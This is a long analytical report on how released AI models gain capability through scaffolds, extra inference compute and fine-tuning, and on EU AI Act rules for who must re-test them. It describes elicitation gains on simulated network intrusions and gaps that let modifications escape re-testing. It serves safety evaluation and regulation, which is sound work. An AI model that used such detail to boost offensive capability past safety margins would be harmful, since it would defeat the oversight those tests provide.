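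Cloud monitoring raises the strongest concerns about privacy. Automated checks on usage figures are much less intrusive than reading customers' work. Lu describes chips that could report how much computing took place and where, without revealing its content. If such chips become practical, governments could collect better figures without a general power to inspect encrypted data. Heim and colleagues think cloud oversight would need to be international to work well, since customers can rent computing power abroad.

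Some protections work even if nobody detects a capability gain. Goemans and colleagues, as well as Ball and Ramakrishnan, want governments to invest in making society harder to attack. For example, a laboratory that sells synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences whether the customer used an old model, a new scaffold or no AI.

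## How much capability grows after release

The four positions rest partly on different expectations about how much a model's capabilities will grow in the months after its release. A safety margin is enough if later gains are small or developers can forecast them well, but somebody has to keep testing if the gains are large and irregular. Researchers have measured the effects of many techniques that cause such gains, but mostly at a single point in time, and more often on mathematics problems or puzzle games than on tasks that could hurt people.

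### Compute-equivalent gain

Results from different benchmarks are hard to compare, because ten more points on a mathematics test may be a bigger or smaller advance than ten more points on a quiz. Davidson and colleagues therefore converted gains into a common unit, the training compute that would have bought the same improvement. Suppose a model scores 50% on a test, and 60% with a new way of prompting it. If a model without the new prompts would need five times as much training compute to reach 60%, the prompts have a compute-equivalent gain of 5. In general:

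compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

Here C is the model's training compute, and C′ is the training compute that a model without the enhancement would need to match the enhanced model's score. Both models should make the best use of their compute, because the enhancement looks better than it is if the larger, unenhanced model is badly trained.

Davidson and colleagues relied on published results instead of running their own experiments. They looked for cases in which a small model with an enhancement beat a larger one without it, preferably from the same family. The gain from the enhancement is then at least the larger model's training compute divided by the smaller model's. In one case, a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters wrote 100 solutions to each mathematical word problem, and a second model, trained as a checker, picked the best. Together they beat a version with 175 billion parameters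 that had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain was at least 26.

Where no such pair existed, they sometimes estimated the gain from how scores rose with training compute. In another mathematics experiment, about 200 times as much training compute raised the score by 20 points. Training the checker on each step of the reasoning, instead of only the final answer, raised it by 8 points. If scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of compute, this gain equals that from about 8 times as much training compute (200^(8/20)).

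The table gives an example of each of the five types of enhancement. "One-time cost" is the compute used for any fine-tuning, as a share of the original training compute. "Running cost" is the inference compute needed for each answer, as a multiple of the usual amount.

| Type | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Fine-tuning a model to use a calculator, search engine, calendar and other tools | Over 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates; none on translation | 0.1% | 1 |
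| Prompts | Putting a few solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one language benchmark, about 2 on two others | None | 5 to 50 |
| Scaffolds | An agent that explores a tree of possible actions | Over 10 in programming | None | About 80 |
| Choosing among answers | A checker that rates 100 solutions | Over 26 on word problems | 0.05% | 200 |
| Better data | Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | About 5 in science subjects, over 67 in hard mathematics | 10% | 1 |

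Most of the enhancements in the survey matched the gain from using more than 5 times as much training compute, and some matched the gain from more than 20 times as much. But a large gain on one benchmark is weak evidence of a gain on another. Training a model to follow instructions matched a more than 3,900-fold increase in compute when people rated how well it followed them, but produced no gain on many standard language tests.

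The numbers may also be too high. People who publish a technique tend to choose tests on which it does well. And if extra training barely improves the score on a benchmark, a technique that does improve it will seem equivalent to an enormous amount of compute. The estimated gain from asking a model to reason step by step varied widely with the models and tests used. Davidson and colleagues first put it at more than 9 on several benchmarks, using a family of Google models in which the largest had too little training for its size. When they repeated the estimate with other models and mostly less mathematical tasks, they got between 1.2 and 2 on seven benchmarks and a meaningless result on the eighth.

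Some of the estimates have since circulated without these caveats. Goemans and colleagues cite the survey for the claim that specialised data can be worth a thousandfold increase in training compute. The claim appears to rest on an estimate that the scientific papers in the table were worth a 1,700-fold increase on one hard mathematics benchmark. That figure comes from a fitted curve, and Davidson and colleagues warn that some of the curve's estimates seem implausibly high. A comparison of two actual models supports only a gain of more than 67-fold, and the curve gives a gain of about fivefold on two easier benchmarks.

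The measure is least useful for agents. A language model without tools can't run code or browse the web, so no amount of extra training would let it match an agent that can. This limitation matters because many of the dangerous uses that worry regulators, such as breaking into a network, need an agent.

The survey is best read as an early estimate because it covers models from 2020 to 2023. Developers have since built many of these techniques into their standard training and products, so a model that already reasons step by step, for example, gains nothing from being asked to.

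### One enhancement, then two, against a sixfold margin

Anthropic's original margin was a factor of six in effective compute, so the compute-equivalent gain allows a rough test of it. Suppose that Heron, with its 8 × 10^24 operations, is just below the warning level, and that real danger begins at six times as much, or 4.8 × 10^25. (For simplicity, this treats training compute and effective compute as the same thing.)

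In July an outsider finds an enhancement with a gain of 5. Heron now performs like a model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations, which is 83% of the dangerous amount, so the margin still holds. In September somebody adds a second enhancement that also has a gain of 5 on its own. If the gains multiply, Heron performs like a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, more than four times the dangerous amount. The margin holds only if the second enhancement multiplies the first one's gain by less than 1.2.

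A second enhancement might add little, because two enhancements often correct the same mistakes. Suppose the model Heron fails 50 problems out of 100. Checking its own work would let it solve 20 of them, and taking the most common of many answers would also let it solve 20, but 15 of those problems are the same. Together the two methods solve 25 more problems, not 40. Enhancements can also help with different tasks. If a question needs only a calculator, adding a better search engine doesn't help.

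AlphaCode's developers added six techniques, one after another, to a programming model that solved 6.7% of a set of contest problems. The successive scores were 6.6%, 7.7%, 6.8%, 10.6%, 12.4% and 12.2%, so three of the techniques slightly lowered the score. Davidson and colleagues estimate that all six together were worth a little over a factor of 6.

They suspect that returns usually diminish in this way, but they found too few studies that measured enhancements both separately and together. The largest gains in their survey came from combinations, though they doubt the individual figures. Some pairs could improve performance by more than the product of their separate gains. For example, a debugger and extra attempts each do little alone, but together they let a model find out what went wrong and try again.

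A fair test of the margin should count only techniques that the developer's testers did not already use. Anthropic's 2023 policy included cheap, known enhancements in the measurement, so the margin had to cover only later ones. Few of the estimates in the survey compare a new technique with the best earlier one. The improved checker gave a gain of about 8 times over the old one, and AlphaCode's six techniques gave about 6 times over an already elaborate system. Either gain would have used up the whole sixfold margin, although both come from mathematics or programming contests and from models much weaker than today's. On this evidence, a sixfold margin was a reasonable allowance for one ordinary advance but left no room for a second.

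### Giving a model more time

The best measurements since 2023 have been of gains from inference compute. McFadyen and colleagues gave six models the same simple scaffold and five attempts at each task, with and without feedback on their answers. The table compares the largest budget that testers commonly use with the larger one in the study, and the gains are averaged across the six models.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
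|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (work at a computer's command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

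Results vary widely between models within the two large averages, and the mathematics result comes from only 12 problems. The gains in programming are small partly because testers already use large token budgets there. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), where McFadyen and colleagues work, reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on TerminalBench by about 25%. Most of that improvement evidently comes before 7.3 million tokens. On HealthBench, by contrast, using more than 600 times as many tokens made almost no difference.

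The gain also depends on feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, and 8.3 when it was not. The researchers also gave credit if any of a model's answers was correct, even if a wrong one later replaced it. Counting only the first or last answer lowered the scores on most benchmarks. An ordinary user who cannot tell which answer is right would therefore gain less than the table suggests. A determined user might gain more, because the researchers deliberately kept their methods simple and did not tailor them to each benchmark.

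These gains are fairly regular, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to set a margin. AISI found in its hacking tests that every doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. If each doubling adds 3 points, running Heron fifty times as long adds about 17, since fifty is between five and six doublings. Testers could then measure success rates at a few small budgets and extrapolate to larger ones. AISI cautions that it ran too few attempts to determine the true success rates precisely, and some curves flatten, so an extrapolation over several doublings could be quite inaccurate.

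The length of a task also helps predict how many tokens an agent will need. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that across 211 software tasks from METR and 78 hacking tasks from AISI, the number of tokens an agent used followed a power law in the time a human expert would take. Testers can therefore predict that a fixed token limit will cut off the longest tasks, whatever the model's ability.

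Regular gains may still be too large for a margin to cover. Ord estimates that ten times the inference compute is worth three to ten times the training compute. One such increase would then equal anywhere from half of a sixfold margin to well beyond it. A developer can avoid the problem by testing with large inference budgets before release, but only up to what it can afford, and later users may be able to afford more.

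### Changing the software around it

Gains from better software have been much less regular. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple puzzle games without instructions, so players must work out the rules and goal by trial and error. The nonprofit ARC Prize runs it and scores models on how few moves they need compared with people. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with ARC Prize's standard software and 100% with software adapted to OpenAI's models, according to results Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

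The earlier GPT-6 Astra had shown a similar gap in September. With the standard software, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted version also keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarises the history when it becomes too long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for both at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it moves:

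| Reasoning effort | Standard software | Adapted software |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, for $26,098 | 98.6%, for $17,332 |
| Medium | 38.6%, for $48,090 | 98.4%, for $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5%, for $38,166 | 98.0%, for $21,298 |

A tester who had only the standard software would have seen the score rise with the model's reasoning effort, and might have drawn a curve through the points. That curve would not have predicted that the model could score 98% at low effort for about half the cost, because extrapolation works for estimating the effect of more reasoning, and this gain came from a different change.

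OpenAI had already found the cause with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model scored 13.3% on the public games with the official software. That software threw away the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the record when it grew too long, so the model had to work out each game again and again. With two settings changed, it scored 38.3% and wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI adds that it had seen surprises of this kind before.

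People outside the developer can also find such improvements. Strands Agents, which publishes an open-source toolkit for building agents, reported that Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 when using its software, against a listed score of 30.16%. The difference between these scores may exaggerate the gain. ARC Prize bases its headline scores on unpublished games, so the two figures are not strictly comparable if Strands used the 25 public games, which anyone can practise on.

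There are still good reasons to test models with a plain set-up. ARC Prize uses the standard software to compare models from different companies on equal terms, and now reports both results. AISI limits agents to 2.5 million tokens when it estimates how long a task they can complete, because without the limit recent models succeed too often for it to calculate an answer. It says this understates what the models can do. Such scores are useful for tracking progress from one model to the next, but a developer who treated one as the most a model could do would overestimate its safety margin.

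### From puzzles to dangerous abilities

The evidence is thinner for most dangerous abilities, and improving at a puzzle game does not make a model better at them. Hacking is an exception, because AISI has tested models on networks built for the purpose. It ran seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on a 32-step simulated attack on a company network and a 7-step one on an industrial control system. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. AISI notes that the person running the model needed no particular technical skill to get this improvement.

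New models brought larger gains. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps of the company attack, and Opus 4.6, released eighteen months later, completed 9.8. A 59% improvement on 9.8 steps would add about six, compared with the eight added by eighteen months of new models. Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, then became the first to complete both attacks in full, according to McFadyen and colleagues. People who regard the base model as the main constraint are therefore right that it has the larger effect. But anyone who pays for longer runs can get a gain equal to perhaps a year of progress, which is too large to leave out of a margin.

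Models also solve more of the shorter hacking puzzles when they can use more tokens. About 8% of AISI's puzzles were solved only in attempts that used at least 10 million tokens, and some needed 50 million. All ten models that McFadyen and colleagues compared on such puzzles were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. These tests are still exercises, though, and a real company may have staff who notice an intruder and shut them out.

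Hacking may also be unusually sensitive to extra compute. An agent that tries to break into a server finds out at once whether it has succeeded, and can try something else if it hasn't. The Decoder reports that extra compute helps most when agents can check their own work like this, and hardly at all when feedback is missing or slow. Someone growing a pathogen may wait days to learn that a step has failed, and the model cannot shorten the wait by thinking longer. The flat results on HealthBench fit this explanation, although giving medical advice is a poor stand-in for making a weapon.

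Fine-tuning seems to show the opposite pattern. In OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss, it raised the biology scores far more than the hacking scores. This may be because biology depends more on knowledge from specialist documents, while hacking depends more on persistence. Two results don't establish this, but they suggest that a developer should not use the same margin for every kind of risk. A developer that has measured the effect of longer runs on hacking has learned little about the effect of a specialist dataset on biology.

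### Gains found later on the same model

Nearly all of these figures compare a weaker and a stronger test of a model at about the same time. They show how much a poor test can miss, which is useful to a developer preparing a release, who can often fix the test. But they do not measure how much more people will get out of a frozen model a year later.

A few cases come closer to showing growth. GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled after the model was on the public leaderboard. But OpenAI had been using both settings in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex, so customers already had the better version. The increase therefore counts here as better measurement rather than growth in the model's practical abilities. The result for Qwen3-4B, which Goemans and colleagues cite, is better evidence of growth because researchers improved a model that was already public, using a new method in which the model repeatedly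 combines its own attempts at an answer. The comparison of DeepSeek-V3.2 with Gemini 3 involves two different models, so it provides little evidence of how either would improve.

In METR's experiment with GPT-4, by contrast, a better scaffold added little to what OpenAI had already achieved. The age of the models may explain the disagreement. McFadyen and colleagues found that on FrontierMath the two oldest models in their study, Opus 4 and GPT-5, stopped improving at smaller budgets than most of their successors did. Davidson and colleagues had already noticed that larger models often gain more from an enhancement than smaller ones.

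If this holds generally, re-evaluation matters most for a developer's recent models, and models two or three generations old need it less often. Developers also could not safely use the modest gains of 2023 to forecast the gains of a model released in 2026. But the methods in these studies suited newer models, which had been trained to work for long periods, and someone could still find a technique that suits older ones.

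### A study that would settle it

To get the missing evidence, researchers would test one fixed model on the day of its release and again every few months, using the best methods available at each date. Davidson and colleagues recommended tracking how gains grow over time, partly to help developers design safety margins.

A government institute that did this with Heron for two years would need to keep the exact January version and a version that does not refuse dangerous requests. Without the second, a trick that stops refusals could look like a new ability. An open-weight model would be the safest choice for a first study, because a company may change or retire a model on its own servers. The tasks would have to stay private because, although a frozen model cannot learn from tasks published after its training, developers can tune scaffolds to any test they have seen.

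Every quarter, the institute would run three versions of the test:

1. The January set-up, unchanged. The score should stay the same, and any movement shows how much of the other results is noise.
2. The January set-up with as many tokens as the original budget now buys. This isolates the effect of falling prices.
3. The best scaffolds, tools and fine-tuning methods of the day, with a fixed amount of money and staff time. This shows what outsiders could have added since the last round.

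The tasks should include practice intrusions and laboratory problems as well as mathematics and programming, to show whether gains on ordinary benchmarks carry over to dangerous abilities. The institute should also test larger models from the same family using the January methods. If Heron with new software matches a larger model that took three times as much compute to train, its compute-equivalent gain is 3, which a sixfold margin would have covered. The margin would not have covered a gain of 10.

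Before the first retest, the developer should write down how much improvement it expects by each date. A large gain that the developer predicted is easier to manage than a smaller unexpected one, because the developer could have set a wider margin at the start. If ten models all improved about fourfold in their first year, as their developers had forecast, that would strongly support testing thoroughly before release and including a margin. If eight doubled and the other two improved twentyfold after someone published a new scaffold, the average would be of little help, and developers would need to watch for such scaffolds and retest when one appeared.

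The computing cost is modest by industry standards. ARC Prize paid $17,000 to $50,000 for each run of GPT-6 Astra through its hidden games, so eight quarterly rounds of one such benchmark would cost about $140,000 to $400,000. Long practice intrusions and skilled testers would cost more. The need for skilled testers is probably the main obstacle, since developers want the same people for their next model.

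Developers could get a rough answer sooner by applying today's methods to models they released in 2024 and 2025 and comparing the results with those they published at the time. They would need the original models, the original tasks and a full record of the set-up. Without that record, nobody could tell whether a higher score came from a new technique or from repairing an old test.

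## Who must re-test when someone else improves the model

A developer can plan tests around its own updates, but it doesn't control when someone else publishes a scaffold or a fine-tuned version. Under EU rules, who is responsible in that case depends mainly on who changed the model and how much training compute the change took. The rules work reasonably well for very large fine-tuning projects but badly for scaffolds.

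### A model's lifecycle

The European Commission published its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) about two weeks before the AI Act's duties for these models took effect. Under the guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with the large training run that builds its general abilities and continues through all later development, sale and use. Any further work on the model by the provider, or by a contractor on its behalf, is part of the same lifecycle, whether it happens before or after release.

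Heron's March update would therefore not create a new model. If Heron were a systemic-risk model, its developer's duty to assess the risks would continue. The Commission suggests combining ongoing measures with more thorough ones at regular intervals and before key decisions.

The Commission also expects the developer of a model below 10^25 operations to track training compute throughout the model's lifecycle, and to notify the AI Office if later training will take the total above that threshold. This is clearer than Recital 111 that the total includes training the developer does after release.

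The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the European Commission bases its enforcement on them, and its download page listed no later version in May 2026.

### The one-third rule

A downstream modifier is a person or firm that changes a model someone else developed, without working on that developer's behalf. The Commission treats the modifier as the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Since this is hard to judge, it uses training compute as an indication. A modifier becomes a provider if

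M > C / 3

where M is the training compute used for the modification and C is the training compute of the original model.

The European Commission chose a ratio because training a large model on a given amount of extra data takes more compute than training a small one. It also reasoned that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification would change the systemic risk.

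If a modifier can't find out or estimate C, which many developers keep secret, it uses a fixed figure instead. For a systemic-risk model, this is a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24. For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22, because the Commission generally considers models above 10^23 to be general-purpose.

The modifier's duties depend on the original model. If the original is not a systemic-risk model, the modifier must document its changes, adopt a copyright policy for the new training data and publish a summary of that data. A modifier based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. The modifier doesn't have to document the parts of the model it didn't change.

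If the original is a systemic-risk model, the Commission presumes that the modified model is too. The modifier must then notify the Commission and meet the Act's strictest duties for models, including evaluation. Recital 109 of the Act limits a modifier's duties to the modification, which makes more sense for paperwork than for testing. Testers can only measure the hacking ability of the whole modified model, not of the modification separately.

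### Two fine-tunes and a scaffold

Suppose Heron's developer releases Heron 3, a systemic-risk model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations. One third of that is 10^25. Three other firms then improve it:

| Modification | Training compute | Share of the original | Above one third (10^25)? | Above the fallback (3.3 × 10^24)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small fine-tune | 3 × 10^23 | 1% | No | No |
| Large fine-tune | 1.2 × 10^25 | 40% | Yes | Yes |
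| Scaffold | 0 | 0% | No | No |

Only the firm with the large fine-tune becomes a provider. The guidelines give a rule of thumb that training compute for many language models is 6 times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. By that rule, if Heron 3 has 200 billion parameters, its developer trained it on 25 trillion tokens. The small fine-tune then uses 250 billion tokens and the large one uses 10 trillion, which is more text than most firms could collect.

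Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that 10^25 operations cost about $7 million. At that price, the small fine-tune would cost about $210,000 and the large one $8.4 million. A budget of $1 million, the minimum for the attacker in OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss, would pay for less than 5% of Heron 3's original training. The European Commission accepts that few modifications may currently meet its criterion, which it describes as mainly forward-looking.

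The scaffold can never meet the test, however much it improves the model, because building and running a scaffold doesn't train anything, so M is zero. With a compute-equivalent gain of 5, Heron 3 performs like a model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations, and with a gain of 100, it performs like one trained with 3 × 10^27. The large fine-tune raises the total training compute only by a factor of 1.4. It could improve the model by much more than that if the firm chose its data well, but the rule would apply even if the firm chose badly and gained almost nothing.

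The fallback also has odd effects. A fine-tune of Heron 3 with 4.5 × 10^24 operations, 15% of the original training compute, is below the one-third threshold but above the fallback. The firm would therefore have to take on the duties only if it couldn't find out or estimate Heron 3's training compute.

The difference is larger for the original Heron, which is below the systemic-risk threshold. Its training compute was 8.08 × 10^24 operations after its March update. One third of that is about 2.7 × 10^24, but the fallback is only 3.3 × 10^22, or 0.4% of Heron's training compute. An outsider who could not learn or estimate the total, and who fine-tuned Heron with 1% of it, would become a provider. The outsider would only have to meet the lighter duties on documents and copyright, so nobody would have to test the model for dangerous capabilities.

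The rules also leave a gap at the systemic-risk threshold. If a firm fine-tunes Heron with 2.5 × 10^24 operations, the combined total is about 1.06 × 10^25, but the firm has used less than a third of the original compute. According to Hacker and Holweg's *The regulation of fine-tuning*, the Commission's draft would have made such a firm a provider because its work took the total over 10^25. The final guidelines don't include that rule, or any explicit rule for several firms that fine-tune a model one after another, each using 10% of the original compute.

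### Changes that use little training compute

Afdideh and colleagues' taxonomy helps show which other modifications the rule overlooks. It classifies techniques by what they change, their purpose, the data they need, how long the change lasts, how much of the model they affect, and the type of model. The most useful dimensions for deciding who should re-test are what a technique changes, how much of the model it affects, and how long the change lasts.

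A one-third rule can cover only techniques that train the parameters, so it misses changes to prompts and retrieved documents. Low-rank adaptation, a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute, trains only a small part of the model, which users can often swap in and out. One firm could publish such a part for programming, another could publish one for planning, and a third could combine them with little training of its own. Tests are easier for someone else to repeat when a change is permanent, because an outsider can examine the changed version later, whereas a prompt may exist for only one session.

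Afdideh and colleagues don't claim that a technique's position in the taxonomy determines whether it needs a new assessment, which also depends on the model's purpose and risks. They leave out controls such as output filters because these don't modify the model. But filters matter for re-evaluation because a company that hosts a model can make it more dangerous to the public by removing one.

Hacker and Holweg would keep the one-third rule but add a second test, which they call consequence scanning. They take it from a method engineers use to list the ways a product could fail and rank them by severity, likelihood and ease of detection. A modifier would become a provider if its change used more than a third of the original compute or if the scan found major new risks.

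Under their proposal, a firm that gave a model access to an ordinary company archive would normally have no new duties, but a firm that connected it to a nuclear oversight agency's files might. A small fine-tune on well-chosen industrial data would usually be harmless, but the same amount of training on hate speech would not be. They also apply the second test to system prompts, which use no training compute. By the same logic, a scaffold built for breaking into networks could make its maker a provider.

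This fits the purpose of the Act better than compute alone, but the modifier does the scan itself and has a reason not to find a major risk, because finding one brings expensive duties. Hacker and Holweg also rely on an analogy with the Act's rules for high-risk systems, and they accept that only the Court of Justice can settle the question. The Commission calls its one-third figure "indicative", which might leave room to act against a dangerous modification below it. In its public FAQ, however, the Commission is less flexible and says that firms become providers specifically when they exceed one third.

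The rules for high-risk systems also cover some modifiers. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think tank report, says that someone who changes a system so that it becomes high-risk may become its provider. The high-risk category covers uses in areas such as recruitment, education and law enforcement, and its duties apply from December 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). A firm that turned Heron 3 into a tool for ranking job applicants would probably need to comply, but one that published a hacking scaffold probably would not, because the category depends on a system's intended use, not its capabilities.

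A scaffold can still change the legal position of the model's developer. The European Commission says that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive in designating it a systemic-risk model. A developer that has persuaded the Commission that its model poses no systemic risk, despite exceeding 10^25 operations, must notify the Commission again if the facts behind that decision change substantially. If the developer had relied on poor results in hacking tests, a scaffold that greatly improved those results would be a good reason to notify the Commission again.

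The original developer of Heron 3 must therefore still assess the effects of the small fine-tune and the scaffold, as part of its continuing duty. Nobody has to assess them for the original Heron unless the Commission designates that model.

### What the developer can see and do

A developer's ability to carry out this duty depends on how people get the model:

| How people get the model | What the developer can see | What it can do after a bad result | Who else can test the model |
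|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own service | Customers' use, within the limits of its privacy terms | Add filters, block accounts, replace or withdraw the model | Customers, and testers to whom it gives deeper access |
| Another company's service | Whatever the host agrees to share | Ask the host to act, or require it to under their contract | The same people, if the host or developer gives them access |
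| Downloaded weights | Public software, posts and research | Warn people, and change future releases | Anyone with enough computing power |

A developer that hosts the model on its own service may notice the July scaffold before anyone announces it, because thousands of coordinated requests from one account look different from ordinary use. The developer can also re-test the exact version customers have, with and without its safeguards.

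If customers fine-tune Heron 3 through the developer's service, the developer keeps the weights. The European Commission notes that control over the weights may be an important factor in deciding who made the modification. It might therefore treat a customer's fine-tune as the developer's work. The fine-tune would then be part of the original model's lifecycle, however much compute it used. This would be reasonable, since the developer could test each risky fine-tune before letting the customer use it.

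When another company hosts the model, the developer needs a contract that gives it usage reports and lets it demand new safeguards. Without these terms, it may know little more than a member of the public. But its legal position is much the same whoever hosts the model. The Commission treats offering a model through a cloud service, copying it onto a customer's computers and posting it for download as different ways of placing it on the market. A developer that uploads its model to someone else's repository is still the provider, and the exemptions for open-source models don't apply to systemic-risk models.

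The developer of an open-weight model has the least control, but can still re-test the model because it has the same weights as everyone else. Outsiders can test it too, without asking permission or worrying that the developer has changed it since release.

### When nobody can recall the model

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to ask a provider to recall a model from the market. Recalling an open-weight model could stop official downloads and commercial hosting in the EU, but it would not delete the copies people already have. A critic could therefore question whether re-testing such a model is worth the money.

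One reason to re-test is to warn the people who can still reduce the danger. Suppose the developer publishes Heron 3's weights in January, and tests in July show that a new scaffold lets the model break into a common type of industrial controller. Companies that host the model can add filters or stop offering it. This won't stop a capable attacker with enough chips, but it will make access harder for people who can't run a 200-billion-parameter model themselves. The testers should tell the hosts and the controller's manufacturer first, since a detailed public warning would also show criminals what to try.

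A re-test also helps defenders decide what to prepare for. If a power company learns that Heron 3 gets past a particular kind of password system but usually fails at the next stage, it knows what to fix first. A general warning that open models are getting better at hacking is of little use to it. In biology, knowing which step of a dangerous procedure the model now helps with could help laboratories and suppliers of genetic material decide which orders to scrutinize more closely. Testers need to re-test soon after a major improvement appears so that defenders have time to act.

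The developer can also use the results to plan its next release. If it expected outsiders to improve Heron 3 twofold within a year and they improved it fivefold, it should leave a wider safety margin for its next model or keep the weights private for longer. Regular re-tests would also make comparisons between models fairer. OpenAI compared its fine-tuned gpt-oss with unmodified rivals, whereas re-tests would show what people can already do with older open models. Developers could then judge more accurately what a new release would add, and whether a series of small additions had together become dangerous.

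These benefits are smaller than the benefit of withdrawing a dangerous model, and they depend on somebody using the results. It would make sense to focus re-testing on the most capable open-weight models and on fields where defenders can respond.

### Developer, modifier or public institute

The best argument for making the original developer responsible is that it already has the access and expertise to test most cheaply and thoroughly. Hacker and Holweg make a similar economic argument for regulating developers in general, since one company can act at the source in place of a thousand firms downstream. One good test by the developer can also inform everyone who builds on the model.

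The original developer's main weakness as a re-tester is that it may not know about the improvement. A firm can fine-tune an open-weight model in private, or use a scaffold that it never publishes. The developer may also have lost interest in the model, moved its testers to a newer one or gone out of business. The law could also stop applying to an old model, because the Commission expects the level of capability that counts as "most advanced" to rise over time. Hacker and Holweg argue for a more stable standard, because otherwise GPT-4 could have lost its classification when GPT-4o appeared, even though GPT-4 was no less dangerous than before.

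Whoever modifies a model is the first to know about the improvement and can test the modified model before anyone else gets it. Making the modifier responsible for re-testing would also put the cost on the party that caused the gain and often profits from it. Hacker and Holweg point out that without such a duty, an organisation could fine-tune a systemic-risk model on hate speech and nobody would have to assess the result. They add that firms that substantially modify a model may be liable as manufacturers under the EU's revised product liability rules, which would give them another reason to be careful.

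But many modifiers can't test well. A student who posts a scaffold on a forum has no version of Heron 3 without safeguards and no biology laboratory. Someone with bad intentions won't test at all, or will test only to see whether the attack works. Lowering the one-third threshold would cover more of the dangerous fine-tunes, along with thousands of harmless ones, but it still wouldn't cover scaffolds.

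Hacker and Holweg would have the original developer test the base model under standard conditions and keep a copy of it, and have the modifier test its own version in the setting where people will use it. If the modified model caused harm, investigators could run the same request on both versions to find out where the fault came from. This works well for a bank that fine-tunes a model for its customers. It is less suited to a scaffold released anonymously, because there is no known modifier to test the modified version.

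A public institute could fill that gap. It would have no product to protect, and it could re-test open-weight models that their developers have abandoned. It could also deal better with scaffolds that work on many models. If the July scaffold improves Heron 3 and ten of its rivals, each developer has reason to test only its own model. An institute could test all eleven and tell defenders which is most dangerous.

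The biggest constraint is capacity. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the EU unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the new powers took effect. If each assessment took six people a month, the whole unit could complete at most 72 a year, with no time for anything else. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 operations in the following months. The unit might be able to test each of them once a year, but not every time someone published a good scaffold. Developers might also do less testing themselves if they expected the state to do it.

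The institute's limited capacity is a good reason to leave most re-testing to developers and make the institute the last resort. Modifiers could have a much lighter duty. A firm that found its scaffold made a model far better at hacking would send the software to the model's developer and the institute before publishing it, as security researchers often do when they find a flaw in a program. The developer would then re-test any model it still offered, and the institute would test the open-weight models that nobody else would. If the developer ignored the firm, it could turn to the AI Office, which already takes complaints from firms that build on a model and think its provider is breaking the Act. An anonymous programmer would probably send nothing, so the developer or the institute would have to find the scaffold itself.

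## Whether re-testing happens and outsiders can check it

Most duties to re-test a released model depend on its developer's judgement. Under the EU Code, the developer decides whether a change is material, and under its own policy it decides whether a model has become significantly more capable. If it decides wrongly, or never considers the question, outsiders see nothing unusual because there is no test to report. Most of what is known about compliance comes from companies' own admissions and from a few people who read their documents closely.

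### What companies have admitted and what others have noticed

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy and listed four shortcomings. It had run a round of tests late, left out basic elicitation, and used tests that weren't designed to establish the sixfold buffer. It had also replaced the tasks that the policy named for testing autonomy without amending the policy, though one reading of the policy required an amendment. Anthropic concluded that all four shortcomings posed minimal risk.

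Weak elicitation is a much more serious problem than a three-day delay. Anthropic had recorded the gaps in its elicitation in an internal report, so outsiders would have struggled to find them before the company published its review. The list is not evidence that Anthropic did worse than its competitors, because a company that never checked its own compliance would have found no problems to report.

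Outsiders can notice a missing document at a model's release more easily than an overdue re-test of an old model, because no public event draws attention to the re-test. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) reports that xAI released its model Grok 4 without a model card, the usual public summary of a model's tests, although xAI had promised in its safety framework to share evaluation results.

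### The Mythos dispute

In 2026 critics accused Anthropic of missing a deadline in its own policy. The dispute concerned a written analysis and a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, not the re-testing of an old one. But it depended on whether a trigger had been met, and the critics had unusually good evidence.

Version 3.0 of the policy had two rules on publishing an analysis between Risk Reports. The first applied "when we publicly deploy a model that we determine is significantly more capable" than those in the latest report. The second applied to models that only Anthropic's staff used, if those models could pose "significant risks above and beyond those posed by our public models". It gave Anthropic 30 days to publish the analysis after determining that it had such a model.

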